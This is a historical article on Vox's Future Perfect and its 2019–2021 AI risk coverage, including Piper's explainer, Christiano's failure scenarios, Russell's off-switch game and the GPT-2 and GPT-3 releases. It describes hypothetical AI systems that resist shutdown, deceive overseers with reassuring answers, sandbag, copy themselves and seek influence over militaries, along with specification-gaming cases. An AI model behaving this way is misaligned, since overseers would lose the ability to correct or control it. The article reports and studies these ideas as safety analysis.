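# Vox's Future Perfect on AI safety, 2019 to 2021

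## What Future Perfect was and how it worked

Future Perfect is a section of Vox, the American news site that Ezra Klein co-founded in 2014. It launched on 15 October 2018 to cover the world from the perspective of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money or work does the most good. Its writers covered subjects that most newsrooms covered only occasionally, such as malaria, cash grants to very poor families, factory farming, pandemics, and the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence could endanger humanity. Between 2019 and 2021, three of its writers, Kelsey Piper, Dylan Matthews and Sigal Samuel, explained the possible danger from AI to readers they assumed knew nothing about it.

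The plan came from Matthews and Klein, who had worked together at the Washington Post. In *Future Perfect* (2019), a conference talk on the section's first year, Piper recounted that Matthews would ask at the Post whether the Senate minutiae they were covering really mattered. Klein would reply that if they covered what did, "we'd never write about anything but malaria." Klein later told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice based on effective altruism, that the movement offered a "framework for thinking about importance" that could help journalists rank stories differently. A Rockefeller Foundation grant let Matthews and Klein try it.

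Matthews led the new section with Elbert Ventura, Vox's senior policy editor, and wrote for it alongside Piper and Abby Higgins, according to Nieman Lab's *Will Vox’s new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018). It published articles, a newsletter twice a week and a weekly podcast. The first day's pieces included an interview with Bill Gates, an analysis of ways out of extreme poverty and an article on epidemics by the official who had run the Obama administration's Ebola response. Matthews set out the section's mission the same day in *Future perfect, explained* (2018). The podcast's first season covered unusual ideas for improving the world, and its second covered how donors had shaped the movements they funded.

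Piper came from outside journalism. She had run the effective altruism group at Stanford as a student, kept a blog for about five years and managed the writing team at Triplebyte, a technology company. By early 2019 only she and Matthews were writing for the section. Piper said in a podcast interview that February that a new colleague from The Atlantic would start "on Monday" (Wiblin and Harris, 2019, *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things*), so Samuel, who had been The Atlantic's religion editor, arrived in about that month. According to Aspen Ideas' *Sigal Samuel*, she covered advances in AI and neuroscience at Vox and the ethical questions they raised.

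The team stayed small for most of the period. EA Forum's *Future Perfect*, an entry in the movement's own online reference work, lists four people in September 2021 and eight by that December. Nobody on the early staff covered only AI. Piper also covered factory farming, biological risks, science funding and voting reform.

### Why AI stood beside malaria

Because money and working hours are limited, effective altruists ask where one more dollar or one more career would do the most good. They compare causes by the size of the problem, the chance of making progress on it and the number of people already working on it. In the interview with Piper, Wiblin named global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks as the three areas most associated with the movement. Malaria is a priority because cheap bed nets prevent deaths, and factory farming is one because it involves an enormous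 number of animals. AI falls under global catastrophic risks.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are familiar examples. Many effective altruists hold that people not yet born matter as much as people alive now. On that view, the loss of every later generation would add greatly to the harm of human extinction, so even slightly reducing the odds of extinction can be as valuable as saving lives from malaria this year. Many people reject the assumptions behind this comparison, which are that possible future people should count this much and that anyone can estimate such small probabilities well enough to act on them.

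These writers worried mostly about AI that did not yet exist. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, so a program that plays only chess does not qualify, however well it plays. Researchers at the time disagreed about whether AGI was near or centuries away. Piper told Wiblin and Harris that the experts she spoke to tended to take one of two positions. Some thought the dangers important enough to work on now. Others thought AGI was so distant, and its design so uncertain, that early work would make no progress. She added that the second view is very different from believing that nothing is wrong.

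AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users actually want. Piper began her explanation with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Developers could not reliably get such programs to behave as expected, she argued. If they built far more powerful programs and let them act in far more of the world without solving that problem, the results could be catastrophic for everyone, including the developers.

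### Between two waves of attention

The public had heard about dangerous AI before Future Perfect existed. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* that machines much cleverer than people could escape human control, and Elon Musk said that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Interest next surged after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and anyone with a browser could try a capable AI system.

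When Future Perfect began covering AI, few outlets followed the alignment problem from month to month. Public discussion of AI focused more on biased algorithms and self-driving cars. The technology kept advancing, and in January 2019 DeepMind showed a program that played the strategy game StarCraft at a high level. Piper imagined a reader who had heard that effective altruists cared about AI risk and perhaps nothing else about the subject.

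She expected articles to have a modest effect in such a period. When a talented student tells friends and family about a decision to work on AI safety, they might say they have heard of the problem and are glad someone is working on it. Or they might think of a "weird Silicon Valley, apocalypse cult thing", as she put it to Wiblin and Harris. She thought the difference mattered to many people choosing a career, and that broad coverage could make the first reaction more likely. Beyond that, she was unsure the public gained much from knowing more.

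### Writing for someone who has just arrived

Vox trained its writers to assume a reader who is "smart but knows nothing about the topic." Piper built her articles around questions that reader would ask, such as why the topic matters, why the obvious solution fails, and what to make of something half-remembered from elsewhere. Her editor often sent drafts back because, after a day of research, Piper had forgotten what it was like not to know the topic.

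On a typical day, Piper sent her editor about three ideas, some tied to the news and some not, and the editor chose one or two. She then read the research, called people in the field and tried to file before going home, while she and her editor traded edits on the previous day's story. A fair number of pieces fell through because the facts turned out to be less clear than the pitch had suggested. In her October 2019 talk, Piper said there were three writers and gave the pace as three to four articles a week, or five in a busy week. That is probably a figure for each writer, since in February she had said she wrote about four.

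Working quickly made accuracy harder in a technical field. Piper checked her own facts, and when Wiblin asked what she liked least about Vox, she first said she wished more people could look over each piece. On complicated subjects, she read quotations back to the people she had interviewed so that they could object if the words didn't reflect what they meant. Some pieces took longer than the daily pace allowed. Her long explainer on AI risk, for instance, took several weeks to write and several more to revise.

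The rule about background knowledge also influenced the choice of AI stories. A writer can repeatedly make the basic case for worry to newcomers, using a new piece of news each time, but it is harder to interest them in disputes among people who already accept that case. Piper told Wiblin and Harris that she was still looking for a way to write about two such subjects. These were the disagreement over whether AI would pass human ability gradually or in a sudden leap, and the difference in approach between OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit in Berkeley. She also said that few complicated ideas stick after one 2,000-word article, though a reader who keeps encountering the subject may look for something deeper.

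### The audience

Piper estimated that by October 2019 about 10,000 people read almost everything the section published. The most popular articles reached many more people, and her piece on the backlash against plant-based meat reached 2.5 million within a few days. Barack Obama had recommended some of the section's articles, and senators shared pieces about their own policies.

Those peaks were not typical. In February Piper had guessed that the median article drew 15,000 to 20,000 views, and she was very happy with 100,000. A report on a new study in global development might get 2,000. She told the conference that AI, by contrast, "does pretty well", but gave no number. Earlier in the year she had said that existential risk, animals and odd big ideas all drew far more readers than global poverty.

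Future Perfect had no page-view targets, though many other Vox departments did. Piper's account suggests that its global poverty reporting needed this protection more than its AI coverage did. When asked what would have happened without grants, she said she expected Vox would have kept the writers but moved them to the topics with the most promising traffic, such as AI and plant-based meat.

### A lens on the world, separate from the movement

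Piper, Matthews and Klein all considered themselves effective altruists, and Piper had taken the job because she thought it one of the best ways she could improve the world. But she insisted that Future Perfect was not an effective altruist project. Just as sports journalists assume that their readers care about sport and report what happens in it, she said, Future Perfect's writers assumed that theirs cared about the most important questions in the world. A publication of the movement might instead report on who had joined which organisation's board, write for readers who already knew the ideas, or choose each story by estimating how much good it would do.

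Future Perfect covered politics and the giving of billionaires such as Jeff Bezos, neither of which was a high priority for the effective altruism movement. Its name deliberately left out effective altruism so that the movement wouldn't be blamed for Vox's mistakes and Vox wouldn't be accountable to the movement. Writers sent readers to GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches charities and recommends a few, as long as they thought it was the best place to send them. Piper said that if GiveWell turned out to be "fraudulently buying yachts", they would report that in detail.

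It is harder to judge how independent the coverage was in outlook. Piper found many of her stories by reading the movement's forum and chat groups, looking for topics that seemed to confuse people there. She also told Wiblin and Harris that she would not expect much good from an AI desk at another outlet unless it hired people with a background in effective altruism. She reasoned that even an excellent reporter struggles with an entirely new beat, and that someone who knows the field knows whom to call. But reporters who learn what matters from a community tend to share its blind spots, regardless of what their section is called. Piper partly conceded this, saying that many readers identified Future Perfect with the movement anyway.

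Piper took the community's worries about publicity for AI seriously. Readers most easily absorb the story that technology companies will do something stupid unless governments regulate them first. She thought some researchers needed the public to understand a harder story, that any developer, whether a company, a government or a nonprofit, may run into technical problems that produce bad results even under rules that look very cautious. Coverage that spread the easier story could use up public goodwill and get in the way later. Another worry was that talk of immensely powerful machines would start a race to build them. Piper therefore tried to make AI sound "as un-sexy as possible", focusing on systems that fail everyone and leaving out the ones that conquer death or settle the galaxy.

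### What she could measure

Piper's one figure for the section's effect came from GiveWell, which asks donors why they gave. Those who cited Vox gave about $250,000 in 2018. She thought this understated the money Vox had moved, because some readers give directly to the charities GiveWell recommends and others leave the question blank. But it overstated Future Perfect's effect, because the section existed for only the last eleven weeks of 2018 and Vox had written about effective giving before that. Most donations arrive in November and December, so she credited the section with some of the total and said the 2019 numbers would make its effect clearer.

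The figure tracks donations to charities that work mainly in global health, so it does not show whether an article on AI alignment persuaded or confused its readers.

Piper also hoped that some readers would join the effective altruism movement. Moss reported in *EA Survey 2019* that, of the 2,137 respondents who said where they had first heard of the movement, fewer than 1% chose Future Perfect, compared with 14% who chose personal contacts. Moss concluded that routes resembling mass outreach, including Future Perfect, had brought in almost no one. But Future Perfect was new, and many respondents had found effective altruism years before it launched, so its share was likely to be low whatever its articles did. A survey of effective altruists also could not measure the effect on the friends and relatives Piper had in mind, who might come to think AI safety a sensible line of work without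 joining the movement.

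## How its explainers argued that AI could be dangerous

Future Perfect's fullest argument about AI was Piper's *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, which Vox published on 21 December 2018 and Piper updated in October 2020. It answers nine questions, from what AI is to how worried the reader should be. The answers build on one another, moving from programs that existed in 2018 to programs that nobody had built, so the later answers have less evidence behind them.

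### From glitches in games to resisting shutdown

Piper began with a change in how researchers built AI. They had once devised the methods for each task themselves, such as ways to detect edges in photographs or rules of thumb for chess. Deep learning instead trains large networks of simple mathematical units on examples, and the program finds the patterns. The same technique worked on pictures, games and protein folding. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Piper that older approaches had produced attractive demonstrations that never led to solutions to real problems, while deep learning kept improving with scale. Computing power explained much of the change. Algorithms that had once seemed useless worked well on better hardware, and the price of computation was still falling roughly tenfold each decade.

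All of this had happened by 2018. The explainers extrapolated that the same methods, with more computing power, might match people at most intellectual tasks. Piper pointed out that nobody had found a limit to what these methods could do and that, by most estimates, AI systems would soon have as much computing power as a human brain. But those estimates are rough, and having enough hardware doesn't mean anyone knows what to run on it. She also described recursive self-improvement, in which an AI that is good at building AI builds a better one, which then does the same, though no system in 2018 came close to doing this.

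Piper's evidence was strongest on specification gaming, in which an AI system scores well on the goal its designers set while defeating the purpose behind it. She took several cases from a list that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, had compiled. In one, researchers wanted simulated creatures to learn to jump, so they rewarded them for how far their feet rose above the ground. The creatures grew into tall poles and flipped over. A program playing the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* exploited a bug that made a key reappear, which raised its score. In another game, a program triggered a bug that earned it close to a million points, and its developers could not explain why.

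Piper relied on *The Basic AI Drives*, a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, to explain how such glitches could lead to catastrophe. Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a system reason to gain resources, improve itself and stop people from switching it off. A chess program takes pieces because that helps it win. It would have the same reason to speed up its calculations, obtain more computers or prevent someone from turning it off mid-game, if it could. No programmer has to ask for this behavior, and the system doesn't have to hate anyone. In Piper's most extreme example, an AI aims to estimate a number as confidently as possible. It could become more confident by using every computer on Earth, and it could get those computers by killing everyone with a biological weapon.

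Omohundro's argument was about what would help a system that plans towards a goal, and Piper offered no example of a system that had resisted shutdown. To resist shutdown, a system would have to represent that it runs on a computer, that people can turn the computer off, and that it could stop them. The Atari programs had no information about anything outside their games. Piper overstated the evidence in writing that AI systems already worked to preserve themselves and gather resources, in the form of odd glitches. The glitches show that designers can't foresee every route to a goal, but they are little evidence of self-preservation.

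Many readers would ask why nobody would simply turn such an AI off. Piper answered that a sufficiently capable AI would predict that reaction. It might give reassuring answers about its plans, or perform below its ability so that researchers kept training it. If it had internet access, it might copy itself elsewhere, so that turning off one computer wouldn't stop it. Developers could keep such systems offline, but they had scientific and commercial reasons to connect them. The deception and copying were extrapolation, but those incentives were easy to observe in 2018.

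The last step in her argument was that startups, large companies and governments were all pursuing AI, so even if most took precautions, the least cautious developer could endanger everyone. This step requires no speculation about machines, since competitors in many industries cut corners. But it leads to catastrophe only if the technical steps are also correct.

Piper included some sceptical views. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought the evidence did not support forecasts of superintelligent machines in the foreseeable future. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, also argued against fearing AI, but he accepted that some people should work on safety. Piper treated this as common ground, but the agreement was fairly limited, because someone can want a few researchers to study a remote danger without thinking it as important as malaria.

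She answered those who thought AGI was centuries away with an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms, and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Experts can be wrong about timing, but AI researchers had also made the opposite mistake, promising human-level machines far too early.

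Piper cited an estimate that about 50 people in the world worked full time on technical AI safety. Some of them worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and she disclosed that she had donated to it. The estimate supported the effective altruist argument that the subject was neglected. It left out academics who studied related problems part time and people who worked on policy.

The 2020 update kept the argument and added newer evidence for its first part. OpenAI's GPT models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, could now answer questions such as which of two objects is larger. Piper argued that a system must develop broad abilities to become very good at the narrow task of predicting the next word. She also noted that OpenAI had changed from a nonprofit into a hybrid with a for-profit arm.

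Her statements about AI's limits are more dated. She wrote that researchers were only beginning to learn how to build a system that could read a book and retain its concepts, but language models now answer detailed questions about whole books. Others also misjudged the pace of AI progress. *AI Safety 101*, an online introduction to the field, reproduces a January 2021 list of tasks described as "nowhere near solved" and adds that GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, had solved all of them except human-level general intelligence.

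### Christiano's two failures, and Matthews's version of them

Three months after Piper's explainer, Matthews wrote about a different way that AI could go wrong. His article of 26 March 2019, *AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier.*, drew on *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, had posted nine days earlier. Christiano doubted the usual picture, in which one malicious system surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone. He described two failures in a world that already used AI widely.

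Part I of the essay starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. Police can count reported crimes more easily than crimes they have prevented, and a company can measure its profit more easily than how much it has helped its customers. Machine learning makes people much better at pursuing whatever they can measure. At first, improving the measures also advances the real aims. Later, the easiest way to reduce reported crime may be to suppress complaints and hide failures. People notice and adjust the measures, but eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to understand, and machines that work by trial and error take over fixing it too.

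In Christiano's scenario, humanity would be "going out with a whimper", and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong. People really would get richer for a while, and a country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

Part II is about influence-seeking behaviour, his term for AI behaviour that gains power or resources and so tends to persist and spread. Training tries a huge number of ways of acting and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence would score well too, because good scores lead people to trust it and use it more. Tests for good behaviour might therefore favour systems that merely appeared good. Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but found it very plausible that it would do so by default. One reason for hope was that training changes systems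 gradually, so they might acquire roughly the right aims before they were capable of this strategy.

If they did not, the systems would be useful for years. Then a war, cyberattack or natural disaster might make some of them fail, and the failures might spread until people could no longer recover. At that point, influence-seeking systems would gain more from controlling what came afterwards than from cooperating. People could also lose control without visible destruction, if military leaders gave an order and the automated forces ignored it.

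Matthews described the outcome of Part I as "human irrelevance, as we become agents of machines we created", which is close to the essay. His account of Part II was less accurate. He wrote that the best way to reach a goal is often to gain influence over other people, as when a startup's founder has to win over investors and engineers. Machine learning would therefore produce programs that were extremely good at influencing people. After society broke down, some people would still follow these machines' advice.

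Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, objected in the comments under Christiano's essay. He said that Matthews had taken "influence" to mean social persuasion and concluded that the scenarios contained no takeover by force. Shulman argued that systems that gain power and numbers tend to multiply, for the same reason that living things are adapted to survive and expand, and that such systems could end up controlling armies. He also blamed the essay's phrasing, which he thought regularly misled readers on this point.

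Christiano agreed that the article was wrong about influence, and said that his choice of word had probably misled people. He had meant "influence" to include control of the military. He thought Matthews's discussion of Part I was "closer to the mark", and admitted that Part II "really is more like Terminator". He and Shulman still differed over emphasis. Christiano preferred to describe the period before robot armies were killing people, because he thought that by then the chance to prevent disaster would be long gone. Shulman replied that readers also needed to know how the scenario ended.

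The error matters because it suggests the wrong defence. People can learn to distrust a persuasive machine, and ignoring its advice after a collapse may keep them fairly safe, but distrust offers little protection against systems that run the police and the army. A Vox reader could also have concluded that the worst outcome was a broken society with manipulative chatbots, when Christiano meant that humans might permanently lose control.

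Matthews also changed the reason a system seeks influence. In his version, influence helps it reach the goal it already has, which is Omohundro's argument applied to people. Christiano told another commenter, John Maxwell, that this was not his main worry, and that he expected influence-seeking to emerge through selection during training. Maxwell had brought up a program that was supposed to win a boat race but collected power-ups instead, where its developers could see it. He argued that a program seeking influence would have finished the race to keep their trust. His example also shows a gap in Piper's explainer, whose game-playing programs exploited their scores without trying to mislead anyone.

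Some alignment researchers also criticized Part II. Richard Ngo argued that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. Wei Dai answered that rebels don't always need to coordinate, since many Chinese commanders became warlords in the early twentieth century without a strong pact. Ngo later reread the essay, found its examples too vague to test, and lowered his confidence in the scenario.

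Christiano thought the most likely outcome was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Dai worried that readers would remember one vivid story as the only danger from AI. That worry applies even more to a news article, which may be all its reader ever sees on the subject.

### Russell's uncertain machines

In October 2019 Piper wrote about a possible remedy in *AI could be a disaster for humanity. A top computer scientist thinks he has the solution.* The scientist was Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, who had just published *Human Compatible*. The technology site Make Tech Easier quoted at length from what appears to be Piper's interview with him. Russell compared the danger to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. In his example, a passenger who tells a self-driving car to reach the airport also cares about pedestrians, and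 no one can list everything else that matters. He did not think adding rules would solve this, because a machine more intelligent than its makers would find ways around their rules, just as people always find ways around tax law.

Russell proposed that designers stop giving machines fixed objectives. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) sets out the three principles in his book. A machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and learn about them from human behaviour. Omohundro had argued that a system with a fixed goal would resist being turned off, but the uncertainty in Russell's design might make a machine accept it.

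Russell and his collaborators showed why with a simple model called the off-switch game. Robbie, a robot, must decide whether to book an expensive hotel room for Harriet. The room's value to her could be anywhere from −40 to +60, with an average of +10, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Robbie asks first, Harriet can approve the booking when she wants the room and switch Robbie off when she does not.

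If every value in that range is equally likely, Harriet approves 60% of the time, for an average value of +30, and refuses the other 40%, for a value of 0. Asking is therefore worth +18 on average, compared with +10 for booking straight away. The whole advantage comes from Robbie's uncertainty, since asking would add nothing if Robbie already knew what Harriet would choose.

The result also assumes that Harriet knows what she wants and acts on it. Russell told Quanta Magazine that people's preferences change and may be hard for machines to work out because people behave so irrationally. A machine might also serve an owner who wants to hurt others. Russell thought programmers could give harmful preferences less weight, but he called this a gut feeling. Christiano credited Russell's team with clarifying what researchers should aim for.

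Building a machine with that aim is a separate problem. In a comment on Christiano's essay, Vlad Mikulik pointed out that a system may pursue a different goal from the one its developers select for. A program could learn to defer to people during training because deference scored well, then stop deferring once it had enough power. Russell's proposal addresses the danger of choosing the wrong objective, but does not by itself rule out the danger that a system will learn a different one.

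### What readers might learn from it

Piper feared that publicity would spread a simple story about careless companies, and her explainer contained material for both that story and the harder technical one. Its ending, about the least cautious developer, fits the simple story, and a reader who remembered only that part might conclude that regulation would be enough. Specification gaming supports the technical story, because the developers of those game-playing programs wrote down a sensible goal and it still went wrong, without any recklessness on their part. In her 2019 conference talk, Piper asked effective altruists to email her when they thought an article was doing more harm than good.

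The effective altruism movement was soon using the explainer to teach newcomers. The EA Handbook (2020), an introductory course, added it on 10 November 2020 and made it the first reading after the introduction to its chapter on AI. Another version of the Handbook put it in the same position in a chapter called "Smarter than us". The article still had readers in the summer of 2025, when some complained that they couldn't finish it without a Vox subscription.

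Piper made the case that AI could be dangerous on *The Weeds*, a Vox podcast, in March 2021. Its host, Matthew Yglesias, played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked whether that danger was real. "I don't think AI risk looks much like Terminator," Piper replied. She said that films about robots that come to hate humanity had damaged the field by making its concerns sound ridiculous. Russell had made a similar complaint about Hollywood and the press. Make Tech Easier reported his complaint beneath a picture of a Terminator and admitted that it was "guilty as charged".

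skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought that Piper and Matthews had both misremembered the films. Skynet, the AI in *The Terminator*, attacks because it identifies people as a threat, and in the sequel it fights back when its operators try to pull the plug. It never expresses hatred. This is very close to Omohundro's argument about shutdown, which Piper had explained to Vox readers herself. She was on firmer ground about the audience, since most viewers probably remember the killer androids better than Skynet's motives.

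In *The case for Terminator analogies*, published in his newsletter, Slow Boring, Yglesias (2022) agreed with skluug and recommended Skynet as a decent introduction to the problem, leaving the androids aside. He recalled that Piper had reacted very negatively when he suggested the comparison. Matthews seems to have been easier to persuade. In what appears to be his reply under skluug's essay, he admitted that he had not seen the film in a while and promised to be clearer about what "influence" meant.

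## How it reported new AI systems and forecasts

Future Perfect's explainers dealt mostly with hypothetical AI systems, but its news reporting covered existing ones. The first of these to cause a public argument was GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 was a language model, an AI system trained to predict text, which can then generate it. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it continued in the same style, sometimes coherently for a page or more.

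### GPT-2 and the argument over its release

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that GPT-2 beat earlier records on several standard tests without any training for them. In one of them, LAMBADA, a model predicts the next word in a long passage, which is hard to do without following what came before. Researchers score it by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. The previous record was 99. GPT-2 scored 8.6, and people score between 1 and 2. The model also repeated itself, changed subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. About half its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and it did worse on technical ones.

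OpenAI published only a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the full model's 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, because it feared people would use them to produce fake news, spam, abuse and impersonations in bulk. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some other researchers could build the same thing, but said that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give everyone time to discuss the consequences.

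Piper's article, *An AI helped us write this article*, came out the same day. As its title indicated, it showed readers the machine's prose instead of only describing it. Within hours, someone had linked to it in a MetaFilter discussion, *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (latkes, 2019). A year later, Piper wrote that GPT-2 had been pretty good and could produce a decent news story with invented sources and organisations, though it did not really understand the world.

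The GPT-2 announcement annoyed many researchers. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance under embargo. Matt Gardner, a language-processing researcher, complained that journalists had seen the large model's results but no researcher he knew of had, and concluded that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up." LeCun joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, had trained programs to fabricate product reviews in 2015. In a blog post quoted on MetaFilter, he agreed that such technology carried risks, but thought GPT-2 was ordinary progress that any of dozens of labs might have made within a month or two.

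The Next Web, a technology news site, said most of the articles about GPT-2 were fairly deep but blamed their headlines, since many people read nothing else. Nieman Lab, which reports on journalism, listed a story called *A new AI fake-news generator may be “too dangerous to release”* (2019), and Arrowsmith Press later recalled a Guardian column headed "Brace for the Robot Apocalypse?" The Next Web also accused OpenAI of manipulating the press, intentionally or not, by sending journalists one email that mixed information about a specific model with a general question about publishing. OpenAI's representatives said they had meant only that they weren't sure GPT-2 was safe, not that it was known to be dangerous.

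Piper's headline avoided that mistake. But her article appeared the day the embargo ended, so she had probably received the early briefing that Gardner resented. Reporters who accept such briefings can test a system before writing about it, which helps accuracy, but the company decides when the story appears and who else can check its claims.

Some people outside OpenAI defended its caution. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019), a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, thought academics had missed why the public was amazed. He had helped develop some of the methods behind such models. He had also warned about their misuse, but few people took the warnings seriously until they saw a working example. He compared OpenAI's decision to the practice in computer security, where someone who finds a flaw is expected to help others prepare before publishing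 it.

Howard also worked out how much protection the delay would provide. He estimated from the model's size and the price of rented processors that training a copy in a month would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. A foreign government planning to disrupt an election could easily afford this, but small organisations that wanted to study the model or build defences could not. Howard was undecided in the end, because releasing the model would bring misuse sooner and withholding it would leave fewer people able to respond.

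In The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, supported OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. He worried most about astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. Someone had already flooded an American regulator with fake comments on internet rules, but the nearly identical wording had exposed them as fake. A model that could write endless short, varied comments would remove that clue. Zelikman accepted that governments and large companies could build their own copies, and he expected one to appear online within months. He still thought the delay was worthwhile as practice for decisions about more dangerous systems.

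OpenAI turned its experiment into a staged release, publishing smaller versions of the model first while watching for misuse. It had started in February with a version of 117 million parameters. One with 345 million followed in May, when OpenAI also gave larger versions to selected partners, and one more than twice that size followed in August. Also that month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released their own copy of the full model and put the cost at about $50,000, almost exactly Howard's figure. OpenAI released its full model on 5 November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

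Critics could cite this outcome as evidence that the danger had been exaggerated, and OpenAI could cite it as evidence that waiting nine months had done little harm. Neither conclusion is certain, because good machine-written comments are hard to detect and few people had the full model for most of that time. Lipton was right that OpenAI had no lasting lead, though the copy of its model took six months to appear.

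### A cancelled ethics board and a billion dollars

Most of Future Perfect's AI articles explained something that a company had already announced, but Piper's *Exclusive: Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* broke news in April 2019. Google had unveiled an outside council on AI ethics on 26 March, with eight members who were to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees soon signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements about transgender people and immigrants, and another member resigned. On 4 April Google told Vox that it was ending the council.

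The council could only advise, and with four meetings a year it would have had little time to examine anything in detail, so its end probably changed little about how Google built AI. The episode was more useful as evidence about voluntary oversight, because it showed that a company could choose its own overseers and dismiss them nine days later. The people who brought the council down were objecting to James's views on living people's rights, and few of them were thinking about superintelligent machines.

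On 22 July Microsoft announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI to pursue AGI. Piper's *Microsoft wants to build artificial general intelligence* (2019) explained AGI by comparing it with familiar kinds of AI. Existing programs beat people at separate tasks such as chess, Go and generating images, and were catching up at translation and news reporting. An AGI would be a single system that could surpass people at all of these tasks. Enthusiasts thought it could deliver centuries of progress in medicine, food and energy almost at once.

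This definition is stricter than the usual one, which only requires an AGI to match people at most intellectual tasks. OpenAI's charter referred to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work." The article's full headline described an AI "better than humans at everything." Readers would learn why the project mattered, but could easily miss the intermediate stage, when a system might do many people's jobs and still fail at things a child finds easy.

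Piper then listed four ways in which AGI might go badly. It might pursue a goal its makers had not intended, or be impossible to correct once it was running. A small group might use it to harm others. Or it might work as planned and leave most of humanity even further behind the rich. The first two are alignment problems. The other two would remain even if researchers solved alignment, because an obedient system would still do what its owner wanted. Piper covered all four in a few sentences, listing economic inequality alongside human extinction without ranking them.

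She ended by saying that the investors must be willing to put safety first even where it slowed commercial development. OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 five months earlier, when the model had no paying customers. In September 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, its successor.

### GPT-3 and what it said about scale

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020 and began letting selected people try it in July. Piper spent several days using it before publishing *GPT-3, explained* on 13 August.

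She told readers that "the hype is real." OpenAI had built GPT-3 with the same basic approach as before, but had trained a larger model on more text, and it did much better on the tests researchers use to compare language models. She quoted Gwern Branwen, a writer known for his experiments with GPT-3, as saying that AI programs lacked self-awareness and would never have a sense of humour, then admitted that GPT-3 had written the quotation. Near the end of the article, she did the same with a remark she attributed to an unnamed "famous" researcher.

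This worked very well as a demonstration, because readers found out for themselves that they couldn't tell the difference. It was weaker as evidence, because two good passages show only what a model can produce at its best, and readers couldn't know how many poor ones the author had thrown away. OpenAI had given a rough success rate for GPT-2, and a similar figure would have helped here.

Piper listed GPT-3's shortcomings. It gave poor answers to careless prompts, which she took as a reason to write better prompts. It could give wrong answers in a confident tone, and she accepted that for many tasks an unreliable program is worse than none. Specialized models still outperformed it at their own tasks. It could take into account only a short stretch of text at a time, a limitation that critics had already noticed in GPT-2 and that OpenAI had done little to fix.

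Most people had assumed that general intelligence would require a detailed understanding of the human mind, while a minority of researchers thought it would emerge once computers had enough power. GPT-3 used a two-year-old design with obvious faults, yet it improved enormously with size, and Piper took this as evidence for the minority view. She reasoned that if returns were going to diminish, they would do so somewhere beyond the roughly $10 million that GPT-3 had cost. She did not claim that scale would be enough, and thought the question would stay open for at least a few years.

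MIT Technology Review had published a less enthusiastic assessment in July, *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* (2020). Both articles drew on Arram Sabeti, an early user astonished by the model, and described uncanny successes and silly mistakes. MIT Technology Review's writer attributed the successes to excellent engineering and compared GPT-3 to a vast scrapbook of snippets from the internet. According to the article's subheading, the model would not bring anyone closer to "true intelligence." Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the hype was "way too much."

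MIT Technology Review and Piper disagreed mainly about which fact about GPT-3 mattered most. In July 2020, MIT Technology Review judged the model by its failures, while Piper judged it by how much it improved on GPT-2, announced in February 2019. The rate of improvement is a better guide to the future, but only while it lasts, and two models are little evidence of a trend. VentureBeat reported that GPT-3 did little better than chance on one test of how sentences relate to each other. GPT-3's creators had warned in their paper that simply enlarging such models might eventually reach a limit, or might already be reaching one.

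Later models supported Piper's view. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used the same general kind of network at much greater cost and passed a simulated bar exam. But developers also changed how they trained models, first with human ratings and later with problems whose answers a computer could check, so size alone does not explain the progress.

### Forecasts with numbers attached

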